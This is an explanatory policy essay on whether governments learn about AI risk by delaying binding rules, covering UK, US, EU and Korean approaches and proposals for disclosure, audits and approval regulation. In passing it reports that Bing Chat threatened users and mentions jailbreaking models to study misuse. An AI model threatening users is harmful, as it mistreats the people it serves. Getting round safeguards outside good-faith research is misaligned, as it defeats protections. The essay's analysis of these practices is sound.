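# Do periods of deliberate regulatory waiting generate learning about AI risk?

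## What deliberate regulatory waiting is and what it promises

Deliberate regulatory waiting is a government's stated choice to delay binding rules in order to learn. Several governments have taken this approach to artificial intelligence (AI). They accept that they may need new rules, but they first want to find out which risks are real and which remedies work.

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) contains one of the plainest versions of the promise. Ministers presented it to Parliament that February in response to a public consultation. They already had voluntary commitments from the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. All seven companies that the technology secretary had asked to publish their safety policies had done so. Leading companies had also pledged priority access to their systems to the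 new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The government wrote that these voluntary actions would allow it to "test and learn what works" and adapt its regulation accordingly. It said that it would not "rush to regulate" but that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured", and it named conditions under which it would consider binding measures.

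The promise of waiting depends on the predictions that understanding of AI risk will improve while the government holds back, and that the government will still be able to act when that happens.

### Waiting and its neighbours

A country can lack AI rules for reasons unrelated to learning. Its government may never have considered the matter, or its legislature may be unable to agree on a bill. Dozens of AI bills were before the US Congress in September 2026, for example, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but a legislature that cannot agree on a bill has not chosen to wait in order to learn. It is fair to ask what a government learned from waiting only if it gave learning as its reason.

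Deliberate regulatory waiting keeps existing law in force and leaves open whether to add new rules, so an employer who uses software to discriminate still breaks equality law. Deregulation means removing existing rules or deciding permanently against new ones.

Regulatory waiting is most likely to be confused with a pause in AI development, because people on both sides of the argument use the word "pause". During regulatory waiting, only the government holds back, and companies keep building and selling AI. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology governance, object to treating such waiting as neutral, because society still takes a course in the meantime. "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision," they wrote in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review.

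Deliberate waiting comes in four main forms. The strictest is a statutory bar, in which a legislature forbids new rules for a fixed period. The US Congress restricted federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight in this way in 2004, and the think tank R Street has cited that as a precedent for an AI "learning period". A bar can also apply to a lower level of government. A draft bill by US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

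Under a voluntary-first policy, the government asks companies for commitments and keeps legislation in reserve, as the UK did with frontier AI. A government can also issue guidance instead of law and rely on existing regulators to apply it. The UK government gave its regulators five principles, including fairness and accountability, to interpret within their own fields, and chose not to write them into law at first.

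The last form is a postponed start or a grace period, in which a law has been passed but is not yet fully enforced. The European Union's AI Act is the largest case. Its rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave the change final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). South Korea's version is milder. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the first year has centred on guidance more than punishment, according to the Korean reporter 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. By September, a study group on improving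 the act was drafting amendments, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*.

It is debatable whether the European delay counts as deliberate regulatory waiting. One official reason for it was that technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard appeared only in October 2026. Waiting for standards does not necessarily teach anyone much about risk. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and did not fix the act's real faults.

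From here on, a learning period means a span fixed in law or policy during which a government bars or postpones new rules so that experience can build up. The European delay has fixed dates, but the UK government set none and said it would legislate when it was confident that doing so was right.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The theory behind much of this debate comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his statement of the problem. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

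Steam trains illustrate the early half of the dilemma. When they were new, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall, officials feared above all that passengers would suffocate at speeds over 20 miles an hour. They paid little attention to the greater danger of boiler explosions, so rules written then would have guarded against the wrong harm.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology becomes harder to regulate later. Its effects become visible only as firms deploy it at scale and people arrange their lives around it. But the same deployment creates owners, workers and customers who have an interest in its continuing and resist control. A government therefore can't wait to learn about the effects without also letting resistance build. Lock-in occurs when this resistance, or the technology itself, has made later regulation much costlier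 or impossible.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes as time passes. Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous irreversibly, while learning by waiting delays the technology's gains. Despite its name, regulatory waiting relies mostly on learning by doing when companies continue to deploy the technology.

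The dilemma is less binding than its starkest wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades in which industrial democracies brought environmental and safety risks under control, though often late. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article concedes that late control counts as success only where the damage builds slowly and can be undone.

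Control was easier where the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, and in systems such as nuclear power and aviation, where a limited number of competent operators could build in layers of safety. It was harder where the causal mechanism was itself new, where the harm depended on how people responded, or where the technology was a diffuse and weakly defined capability. General-purpose AI looks like one of the harder cases, but many of its uses do not. For example, software that screens out qualified women causes a harm already described in discrimination law. The case for waiting may therefore be weak for one AI risk and reasonable for another. Arguments that treat "AI regulation" as a single thing tend to obscure this difference.

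Collingridge himself thought there were ways to deal with his dilemma. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticised it, and identifies three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and the power of the actors involved. His remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, included keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error and managing its entrenchment. All of these aim to keep later correction possible. On that view, the length of a wait matters less than whether the government can still change course at the end of it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser make a similar argument about rules. They say legislators don't have to choose between acting badly now and losing control later, because they can revise what they pass. They admit that in practice rules tend to persist even after the evidence has changed.

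### Four steps from a fault to a decision

A government learns from waiting only if a risk becomes observable, someone then detects it, the information reaches the government, and that information affects a decision.

The UK government's paper contains an invented case that can be followed through all four. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that shortlists candidates automatically. The vendor built the tool on another company's foundation model, a large model that other firms adapt to their own uses. That company had trained the model on biased employment records, so the tool begins to reject good applicants from the groups that past employers passed over.

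Those rejections revealed the risk. Waiting would not have revealed it if the firm had hired nobody that year, or if the fault had appeared only in a more capable model. Regulators who wait learn only from harms that occur during the wait, which is a serious limit if the most important harms are rare or will come from future systems.

A discriminatory tool is hard to detect because each applicant sees only their own rejection and nobody outside the firm sees the pattern. In the government's example, a Ms Smith asks why she was turned down, gets an unsatisfactory answer and files a discrimination claim, and the investigation exposes the tool. Most people would apply somewhere else instead of pursuing a claim.

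Suppose the firm settles with Ms Smith privately and switches to another product. If no law obliges the firm or the vendor to tell a regulator, the regulator doesn't learn what happened, and the vendor's other customers go on using the tool. To continue the invented example, say the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people in a year, 40 of them work out why, and 5 of those cases reach the authority. The reporting rate, meaning the share of actual incidents that someone detects and that reach the authority, is then 0.5 percent. If 10 cases arrive the next year, the regulator cannot tell whether the tool made more errors or people reported more of them.

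Companies and campaigners also send government information on their own initiative, for instance in public comments on proposed rules, but even a large amount of it can leave government with a one-sided view. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in such comments to US federal agencies, warns of "information capture", in which regulated parties gain control over the decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

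Finally, even if Ms Smith's case reaches a regulator, it still has to change something. The UK paper observes that equality law can struggle to hold anyone liable except the firm that used the tool, so an official who fully understood the fault might be unable to act against the company that caused it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds a similar weakness in disclosure rules, arguing that published information achieves little unless it is detailed enough to act on, someone enforces its accuracy, and it changes how developers behave. The regulator's decision need not be a new rule, since one who studies the reports and concludes that existing law is enough has learned as much as one who drafts a bill.

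Each step depends on the one before it, so doing one well cannot make up for failure in another. Excellent testing doesn't help the regulator if the company keeps the results to itself, and a well-staffed regulator learns nothing from faults that nobody noticed. A regulator that receives no reports for a year also cannot tell from that alone whether the tools worked well or nobody passed the failures on, and a government that wants to keep waiting will be tempted to assume the tools worked.

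### What there is to learn

"Test and learn" does not specify what a government is trying to learn. It may want to know about the risk, such as how often and how badly hiring tools discriminate. It may want to know about the remedy, such as whether an audit before sale would have caught the fault and how much it would have cost. Or it may want to know whether companies keep their promises, such as a vendor's pledge to check its tool for bias.

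These call for different evidence. Complaints like Ms Smith's provide some evidence about the risk but almost none about audits. To learn about audits, somebody has to carry them out and compare the results with what happens without them. Somebody independent also needs to see the vendor's records to find out whether it kept its pledge.

The UK government wanted all three. It called its first challenge "one of knowledge", since it did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. It also hoped to find out what works. Finally, it said it would have to stay vigilant about compliance, because competition between companies was intense and commercial incentives might not always match the public good. The seven published safety policies help only partly with this last concern. The government learned from them what the companies had promised, which is the first step in checking compliance.

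### Two kinds of rules

Much of the dispute over waiting depends on which kind of rule a government is delaying. Evidence-gathering rules require disclosure, reporting, testing or access, without dictating how a product is built or used. Substantive rules forbid, license or limit what companies may build, sell or do. For the hiring tool, a duty to report rejection rates for men and women would be an evidence-gathering rule, while a ban on rejecting anyone without human review would be a substantive one.

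Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, draw nearly the same distinction between "substantive" regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, and "process" regulation, such as a required nutrition label. Their process category is a little wider, since it covers any limit on how developers work. They argue that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise recommend "evidence-generating policy", including a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release.

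Of the four steps, such rules mainly help with detecting harm and getting information to government, the steps most likely to fail in the hiring case. A government can therefore delay substantive rules while passing laws to gather evidence, and the disagreement with supporters of restraint may be narrower than it sounds. R Street itself counts transparency measures among the less restrictive tools that would remain available during a moratorium. The extent of the remaining disagreement depends on whether those measures are compulsory.

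A rule can also change from one kind to the other. A duty to test a hiring tool and file the results gathers evidence, but once the law bans the sale of tools with poor results, the same test becomes a licensing requirement.

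## The case for waiting before making rules

The fullest arguments for waiting come from American writers who want light regulation of technology in general. They argue that early rules tend to aim at the wrong harms, that bad rules are hard to repeal, that existing law already covers much of the damage AI can do, and that lawmakers learn which problems are real by watching people use the technology.

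Legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. They hold that good policy comes from experience, and that a legislature that acts at once cuts short the experience it needs. Their main AI example is the compute threshold. Bills such as California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act used compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to decide which models would face the strictest duties. The drafters wanted to cover only the very largest models, but training runs keep growing, so a threshold that once singled out a few extreme cases soon covers ordinary ones. Compute may also be a poor guide to danger.

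This would matter less if legislatures corrected their mistakes quickly. Dickinson and Frazier think they rarely do, because firms reorganise around a statute and compliance staff then have a stake in keeping it. A mistaken rule in a large market can also affect people elsewhere. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, and it spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health was understood only later.

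Dickinson and Frazier would leave most disputes to the common law, the rules judges build up case by case. If a chatbot defames someone or an autonomous machine injures a bystander, a court can ask the questions it already asks about publishers and manufacturers. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody could have predicted before a product went on sale, so people can learn about risks under this approach too. If legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier want it to take effect only when an agency can enforce it and to expire unless evidence justifies renewal. They doubt that politicians have the patience for this.

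Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, applies the financial concept of a "real option" to regulation. A company with a real option has the right, but no obligation, to make an investment later. If it could build a factory now or next year, building now means it can't respond to what it would have learned in between. Rinehart thinks a new rule likewise uses up option value, the worth of keeping a decision open until one knows more, so the rule's benefits have to cover that loss as well as its ordinary costs. Regulators' flexibility creates legal uncertainty for companies, and Rinehart suggests that this is why some large firms ask for federal legislation.

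In the post, Rinehart mostly assumes that regulators will learn something while they wait and can still act afterwards. Rinehart does argue that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), but doesn't say who would do the detecting or what access they would need.

### Thierer's learning period

Adam Thierer of R Street had already turned similar ideas into a proposal for Congress in May 2024. His "learning period" moratorium would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also override state and local laws that interfered with a national market in advanced AI services.

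Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection, intellectual property, the environment and national security would stay in force. Governments could enforce them against AI companies and fill gaps where necessary. States would keep some of their traditional areas of authority, including education, insurance and law enforcement.

Thierer promised that small firms and open-source developers would get room to grow, and that policymakers would get time to work out which problems deserve regulation. Policymakers would "gain knowledge by testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules".

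The proposal does little to produce that knowledge. Congress would ask federal agencies for two studies, one on how their existing policies already apply to AI and whether those policies overregulate it, and another on how AI could improve government services. Neither study requires new data from companies. An agency could finish both without learning of any AI failure, since they cover only its own policies and operations. Thierer also set no length for the moratorium and no criteria for ending it. Detection and reporting, the middle two of the four steps from a fault to a decision, would depend on whatever litigants, journalists and companies happened to bring forward.

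Thierer repeated the proposal to a House working group in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). By then the pressing concern was the number of bills. Legislators across the United States had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024, and many of them defined basic terms like "developer" and "high-risk" differently. Thierer wanted the moratorium, at a minimum, to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models. He also urged Congress to consider extending it to laws against AI discrimination, such as Colorado's.

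His historical evidence is the internet, where Congress and the Clinton administration chose restraint in the 1990s. By 2022, the digital economy accounted for 10 percent of US output and 8.9 million jobs. Even if restraint caused all of this growth, growth figures can't show that Congress used the time to learn which online harms needed rules.

### From a learning period to a ten-year bar

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a much blunter version inside a large budget bill. For ten years, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explained that states could still apply general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and Congress and federal agencies could write AI rules.

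Learning had largely dropped out of the case for a moratorium. Frazier and Thierer noted that the draft did not state its overall purpose, and the benefits they listed were national uniformity, innovation and lower compliance costs. The moratorium would also have applied to some of the rules most useful for learning. If a state required impact assessments only from companies using AI models, they wrote, the moratorium could override that requirement. They cited reporting duties and outside audits in New York and Illinois bills as examples of the costs a moratorium would avoid. Such rules gather evidence, so a government waiting in order to learn would have reason to want them.

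House leaders had put the bar in a budget bill partly because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, House leaders planned to attach preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, to the annual defence bill, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*. The legal research institute LawAI thought a moratorium was unlikely to survive in that bill, and Congress passed the bill without one.

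President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state rules but spare those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

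The order's reasons were the race with foreign adversaries, the burden of 50 different state regimes and alleged ideological bias in models. Learning about risk was not among them, so it is hard to count the order as deliberate regulatory waiting. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard, which could in principle produce evidence. But it also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws whose disclosure duties might violate the Constitution.

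Trump's order against state AI regulations had limited force because only Congress and the courts can overturn a state law (JD Supra, *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026*). Six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### How the premises hold up

The claim that early rules aim at the wrong harms is strongest where a law contains a technical guess, such as a compute threshold. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting an agency update the number, though the agency may be slow to do it. The furniture example is weaker than it looks, because sofas were not a new technology when California regulated them and fire was a real danger. The state chose a bad remedy for a familiar harm, so the case shows that rules can go wrong and spread, but not that acting early caused the problem.

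Colorado's experience complicates the claim that rules are hard to repeal. Its governor signed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024, and the state had repealed it by July 2026, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Dickinson and Frazier could fairly reply that this law was easy to repeal because Colorado had postponed its start to the end of June 2026, so companies had had little time to build their business around it. A law that has been in force for ten years would be a better test of the claim.

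If statutes are hard to undo, however, so are statutes that forbid regulation. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, one of Thierer's precedents, began as a temporary measure, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. Dickinson and Frazier also expect impatient legislators to neglect the reviews meant to check temporary rules. But the same legislators would have to study the evidence during a moratorium, and it isn't clear why they would be more diligent about that.

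Existing law does reach AI companies, and supporters of waiting have good recent evidence for this. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, has also cited existing law as a reason to oppose new AI statutes, according to Charles (2026) in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*.

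But such suits usually follow the harm, and these came almost four years after ChatGPT's release. They also depend on someone noticing. The rejected job applicants in the UK government's example had a remedy in equality law, but most would never have known to use it. Dickinson and Frazier answer that courts have dealt with opaque products before, including medicines and aircraft, by easing the burden of proof on injured people. That helps people who already suspect the product, but not those who don't know software was involved.

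Current laws may also miss harms that their drafters did not foresee. Minnesota's legislature saw enough of a gap to ban AI tools that turn pictures of clothed people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban, and the Justice Department filed in its support, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling therefore settles little about whether states may pass such laws, and xAI has appealed.

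The claim that waiting produces learning depends most on the last premise, that use reveals which problems are real. This is true of harms that are visible and that someone has a reason to report. For other harms, a government needs some way to collect evidence, and the obvious way is to require it. Dickinson and Frazier object that if a law demands audits and disclosures but provides no money for experts to evaluate them, paperwork piles up without improving understanding. They compare this to federal environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although government auditors found little information on the costs and benefits of the process. This is a good argument for funding evaluators before demanding reports, but it gives no reason to expect that a government with neither evaluators nor reports will learn more.

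A government also can't learn whether a proposed rule would work by watching people use AI. Thierer wanted to test "policies" as well as predictions, but a moratorium stops most of the policies from being tried. Supporters could reply that Congress can watch Europe or South Korea instead, though the results might not apply to American courts and companies.

### A narrower moratorium

This last difficulty led the journalist Gideon Lichfield to a compromise. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, Lichfield (2025) distinguishes laws about how companies develop AI from laws about how people use it, comparing them to design rules for carmakers and speed limits for drivers. He accepts a moratorium on development laws, because 50 sets of conflicting demands would burden developers and favour the largest firms. He would leave states free to regulate uses such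 as election deepfakes or hiring software. Laws on use are the great majority, and he thinks their variety is useful because lawmakers who want a learning period would learn more from 50 simultaneous experiments than from none.

Lichfield presents this as close to Thierer's original idea, but a month earlier Thierer had asked Congress to consider also blocking AI discrimination laws, which largely concern how AI is used. Calling the states a "controlled experiment" is an overstatement too, since they choose their laws for political reasons. Someone would still have to collect the results, and a company may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would make the states harder to compare.

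A larger weakness of the compromise is that it lets states experiment most with rules for fairly familiar harms, such as fake images and biased hiring, and least with rules for the risks of frontier models, where governments know less and developers hold much of the evidence. Lichfield's example of a development law, a New York bill, would have required safety protocols and audits. A narrow moratorium would therefore need a federal source of evidence to replace what states could no longer demand.

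Congress has since moved towards that combination. A draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would, for three years, bar only state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

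A Senate draft bill would do much more than gather evidence. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, predicted that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and the draft fits that prediction. In 2025, the House had offered the states' defenders almost nothing in exchange for a ten-year bar on state AI laws.

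As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress was still far from a consensus and that Trump opposed regulation. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but see a chance of a federal standard. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would also have to get past a presidential veto and sees this as an opening for light-touch rules.

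## The case for requiring evidence by law from the start

Opponents of waiting argue that governments should pass evidence-gathering rules at once because they know too little about the risk. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its testers found and what customers have complained about, while a government knows only what the developer chooses to publish and what outsiders discover. If companies keep unflattering facts to themselves, a government that waits until it understands the risk may wait a very long time.

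Casper and colleagues make this case most fully. They criticize the demand that AI policy be "evidence-based". Governor Gavin Newsom of California invoked empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the investor Martin Casado argued that government should keep to existing rules until it understands the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Casper and colleagues value evidence too, but they object to holding a rule that only asks for information to the same standard of proof as a rule that bans a product, because a government that won't ask for information until it knows more gives up one of its ways of learning.

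### Why companies keep evidence to themselves

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem after users detected it, but never published a report on the technical and management choices that led to it. Although nobody came to harm, other developers and regulators lost the chance to learn from the failure.

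The threat of lawsuits can make companies more secretive. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. Dickinson and Frazier rely on lawsuits to reveal facts about failures, but a lawsuit can't reveal what nobody wrote down. Casper and colleagues think that a legal duty to document dangers, combined with outside scrutiny, would reverse the incentive. A company has a reason to reduce its risks if it must record them and a court can compare its records with its rivals'.

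Other gaps in the evidence would exist even if every company were candid. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. For example, developers can train a model to stop making openly hateful statements while subtler biases remain, and many safety benchmarks track a model's general ability more than its safety. A good record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches did before it exploded in 1986. These problems are at least as strong a reason for public research funding as for disclosure laws, because requiring a company to report its test results doesn't help much if nobody has a good test.

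### Tobacco and fossil fuels

The historical part of the argument draws on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway about industries that delayed regulation by stressing scientific uncertainty. Casper and colleagues present three unlabelled quotations to the effect that the evidence does not yet justify acting, and invite the reader to guess the source of each. They come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

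The similar wording proves little, because an honest sceptic and a paid one would both ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp. The precedents also support only part of their remedy. By 1965 the US surgeon general had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the government mainly lacked the will to act. Compulsory disclosure would have been more useful for revealing what companies knew privately, such as the severe harm from climate change that fossil fuel companies anticipated in internal reports.

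### Fifteen goals, seven jurisdictions

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals that governments could pursue without first agreeing on which AI risks matter most. Governments would set up institutes to study and test AI. Developers would register their frontier systems, including those they never release. They would document each system's intended behaviour and risks, along with their security, computing use, shutdown procedures and plans to reduce those risks. They would also assess risks themselves, have an independent party do the same, and report on how their systems are used after release.

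Regulators would see all of this documentation, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require serious incidents to be reported.

The February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions found large gaps. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and partly adopted five. China and South Korea had each fully adopted three. The UK, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute. Brazil had nothing in force, though a pending bill covered several goals. No jurisdiction gave courts the power to compare developers' documents.

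The UK result fits poorly with the government's promise to "test and learn". The UK had a well-regarded body for studying evidence, but no law required anyone to send it evidence. However, the comparison counts legal requirements, so it doesn't measure how much any government had learned, and many of the EU's duties had not yet taken effect.

### Using evidence and producing it

Casper and colleagues disagree less with some of the people they criticise than their tone suggests. For example, they criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers that asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. But the article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, and Casper and colleagues complain mainly that it gave regulators no particular role in these. The California report on frontier AI, which has the same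 first author as the article, later moved closer to Casper and colleagues' position by recommending evidence-generating policy.

Such a policy has to define what counts as evidence. Health officials usually mean clinical trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical models and forecasts. A government that accepts only observed harm as evidence for AI policy is therefore applying a stricter standard than it uses for its own budget.

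A legal requirement also has to cover evidence that companies do not produce themselves. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, a researcher often has to jailbreak it, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Many developers' terms of service forbid this, so the researcher risks a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which would protect people who do such work in good faith and responsibly report what they find. This would place little burden on developers, and it doesn't depend on their willingness to look for problems. Where developers do hire outside testers, readers need to know who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.

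### Making market entry depend on evidence

A government can go further and require a maker to run experiments before selling a product. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls this approval regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way.

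Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, explains why the combination produces so much evidence. The regulator usually wants more proof than the company itself would need, so the company runs more tests than it otherwise would. A drug company also has a reason to behave well, because it earns most from its newest products and will need the regulator's approval again.

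Companies deliver evidence much more slowly once they have approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. By the end of 2020, more than 70% of the follow-up studies and reports due on drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late. The most likely explanation is that the FDA gave up most of its leverage when it approved the drugs. Most of the AI disclosure duties that Casper and colleagues propose would not be backed by a power to block release, so companies may be slow to meet them too.

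Carpenter still doubts that the FDA's model would suit frontier AI. A molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, so regulators can pool thousands of cases. But other people can cheaply modify an AI model, and it is unclear which modified versions would count as new products. The harms are also harder to count. Insurers often work with a simple sum:

X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ

Here X is the total harm over some period, n is the number of harmful events and each Y is the harm from one event. After about a century of pharmacology, regulators can estimate both the number of events and the harm from each for a drug that damages the liver. For frontier AI, there is no agreed list of harmful events or basis for estimating how bad the worst would be. Carpenter suggests that regulators would have to write detailed scenarios of harms that have never happened, without basing policy on the most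 frightening one.

He therefore prefers to begin with a lighter requirement, such as registration, and learn from it. Officials could see what evidence it produces and how much it would cost to ask for more. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval regulation might work for AI, is more favourable to the idea, but it also lists measures that governments should pursue before they apply such regulation to frontier models.

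### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), of the legal research institute LawAI, propose something between waiting and licensing. Governments would avoid most substantive rules for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock think that AI has a real chance of transforming society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, and that governments need years to build the necessary expertise.

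They divide evidence-gathering rules by who receives the information. Companies would publish what they can reveal without harming themselves and report sensitive details, such as security measures, to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Since Casper and colleagues made their comparison, California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies.

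Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. A federal law would need to protect employees who disclose dangers even when no existing rule has been broken. By April 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal.

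Above all, they want governments to hire more experts. They say the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, but still far too little. They would spend money on a measure with only a 5 percent chance of helping.

Winter and Bullock agree with Thierer that early substantive rules often miss their target. They cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They disagree with him about what a government should do in the meantime. Under his learning period, the government would only have enforced existing law and studied its own policies, whereas they want it to collect information from companies and recruit people who can interpret it. They also oppose a broad bar on state laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so they expect it would neither repeal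 such a bar nor soon replace the state rules with federal ones.

Winter and Bullock differ less with Casper and colleagues. Both groups support reporting, audits and whistleblower protection now. But Winter and Bullock accept these measures only if they barely slow innovation, and they are firmer about postponing substantive rules. Casper and colleagues say only that ignorance "can be" a legitimate reason to postpone such rules, and not necessarily a decisive one. They also want disclosure to change companies' behavior during the wait, through courts and public pressure, while Winter and Bullock mainly want it to inform government.

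Winter and Bullock disagree most with supporters of approval regulation about licensing. Under their plan, a company could release a model while officials were still reading about its dangers. They accept this because they think new technologies have usually done more good than harm, and because AI might prevent disasters. But if the stakes justify almost any public spending, it is hard to see why they would never justify a modest delay before release.

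### Three objections

Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Casper and colleagues answer that disclosure costs much less than substantive regulation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps Casper and colleagues list, but this does not help a start-up. Legislators usually respond by exempting smaller companies or asking less of them, as the FRONTIER Act would.

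Exemptions leave gaps in the evidence, though. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, but this would give officials more power over who must comply.

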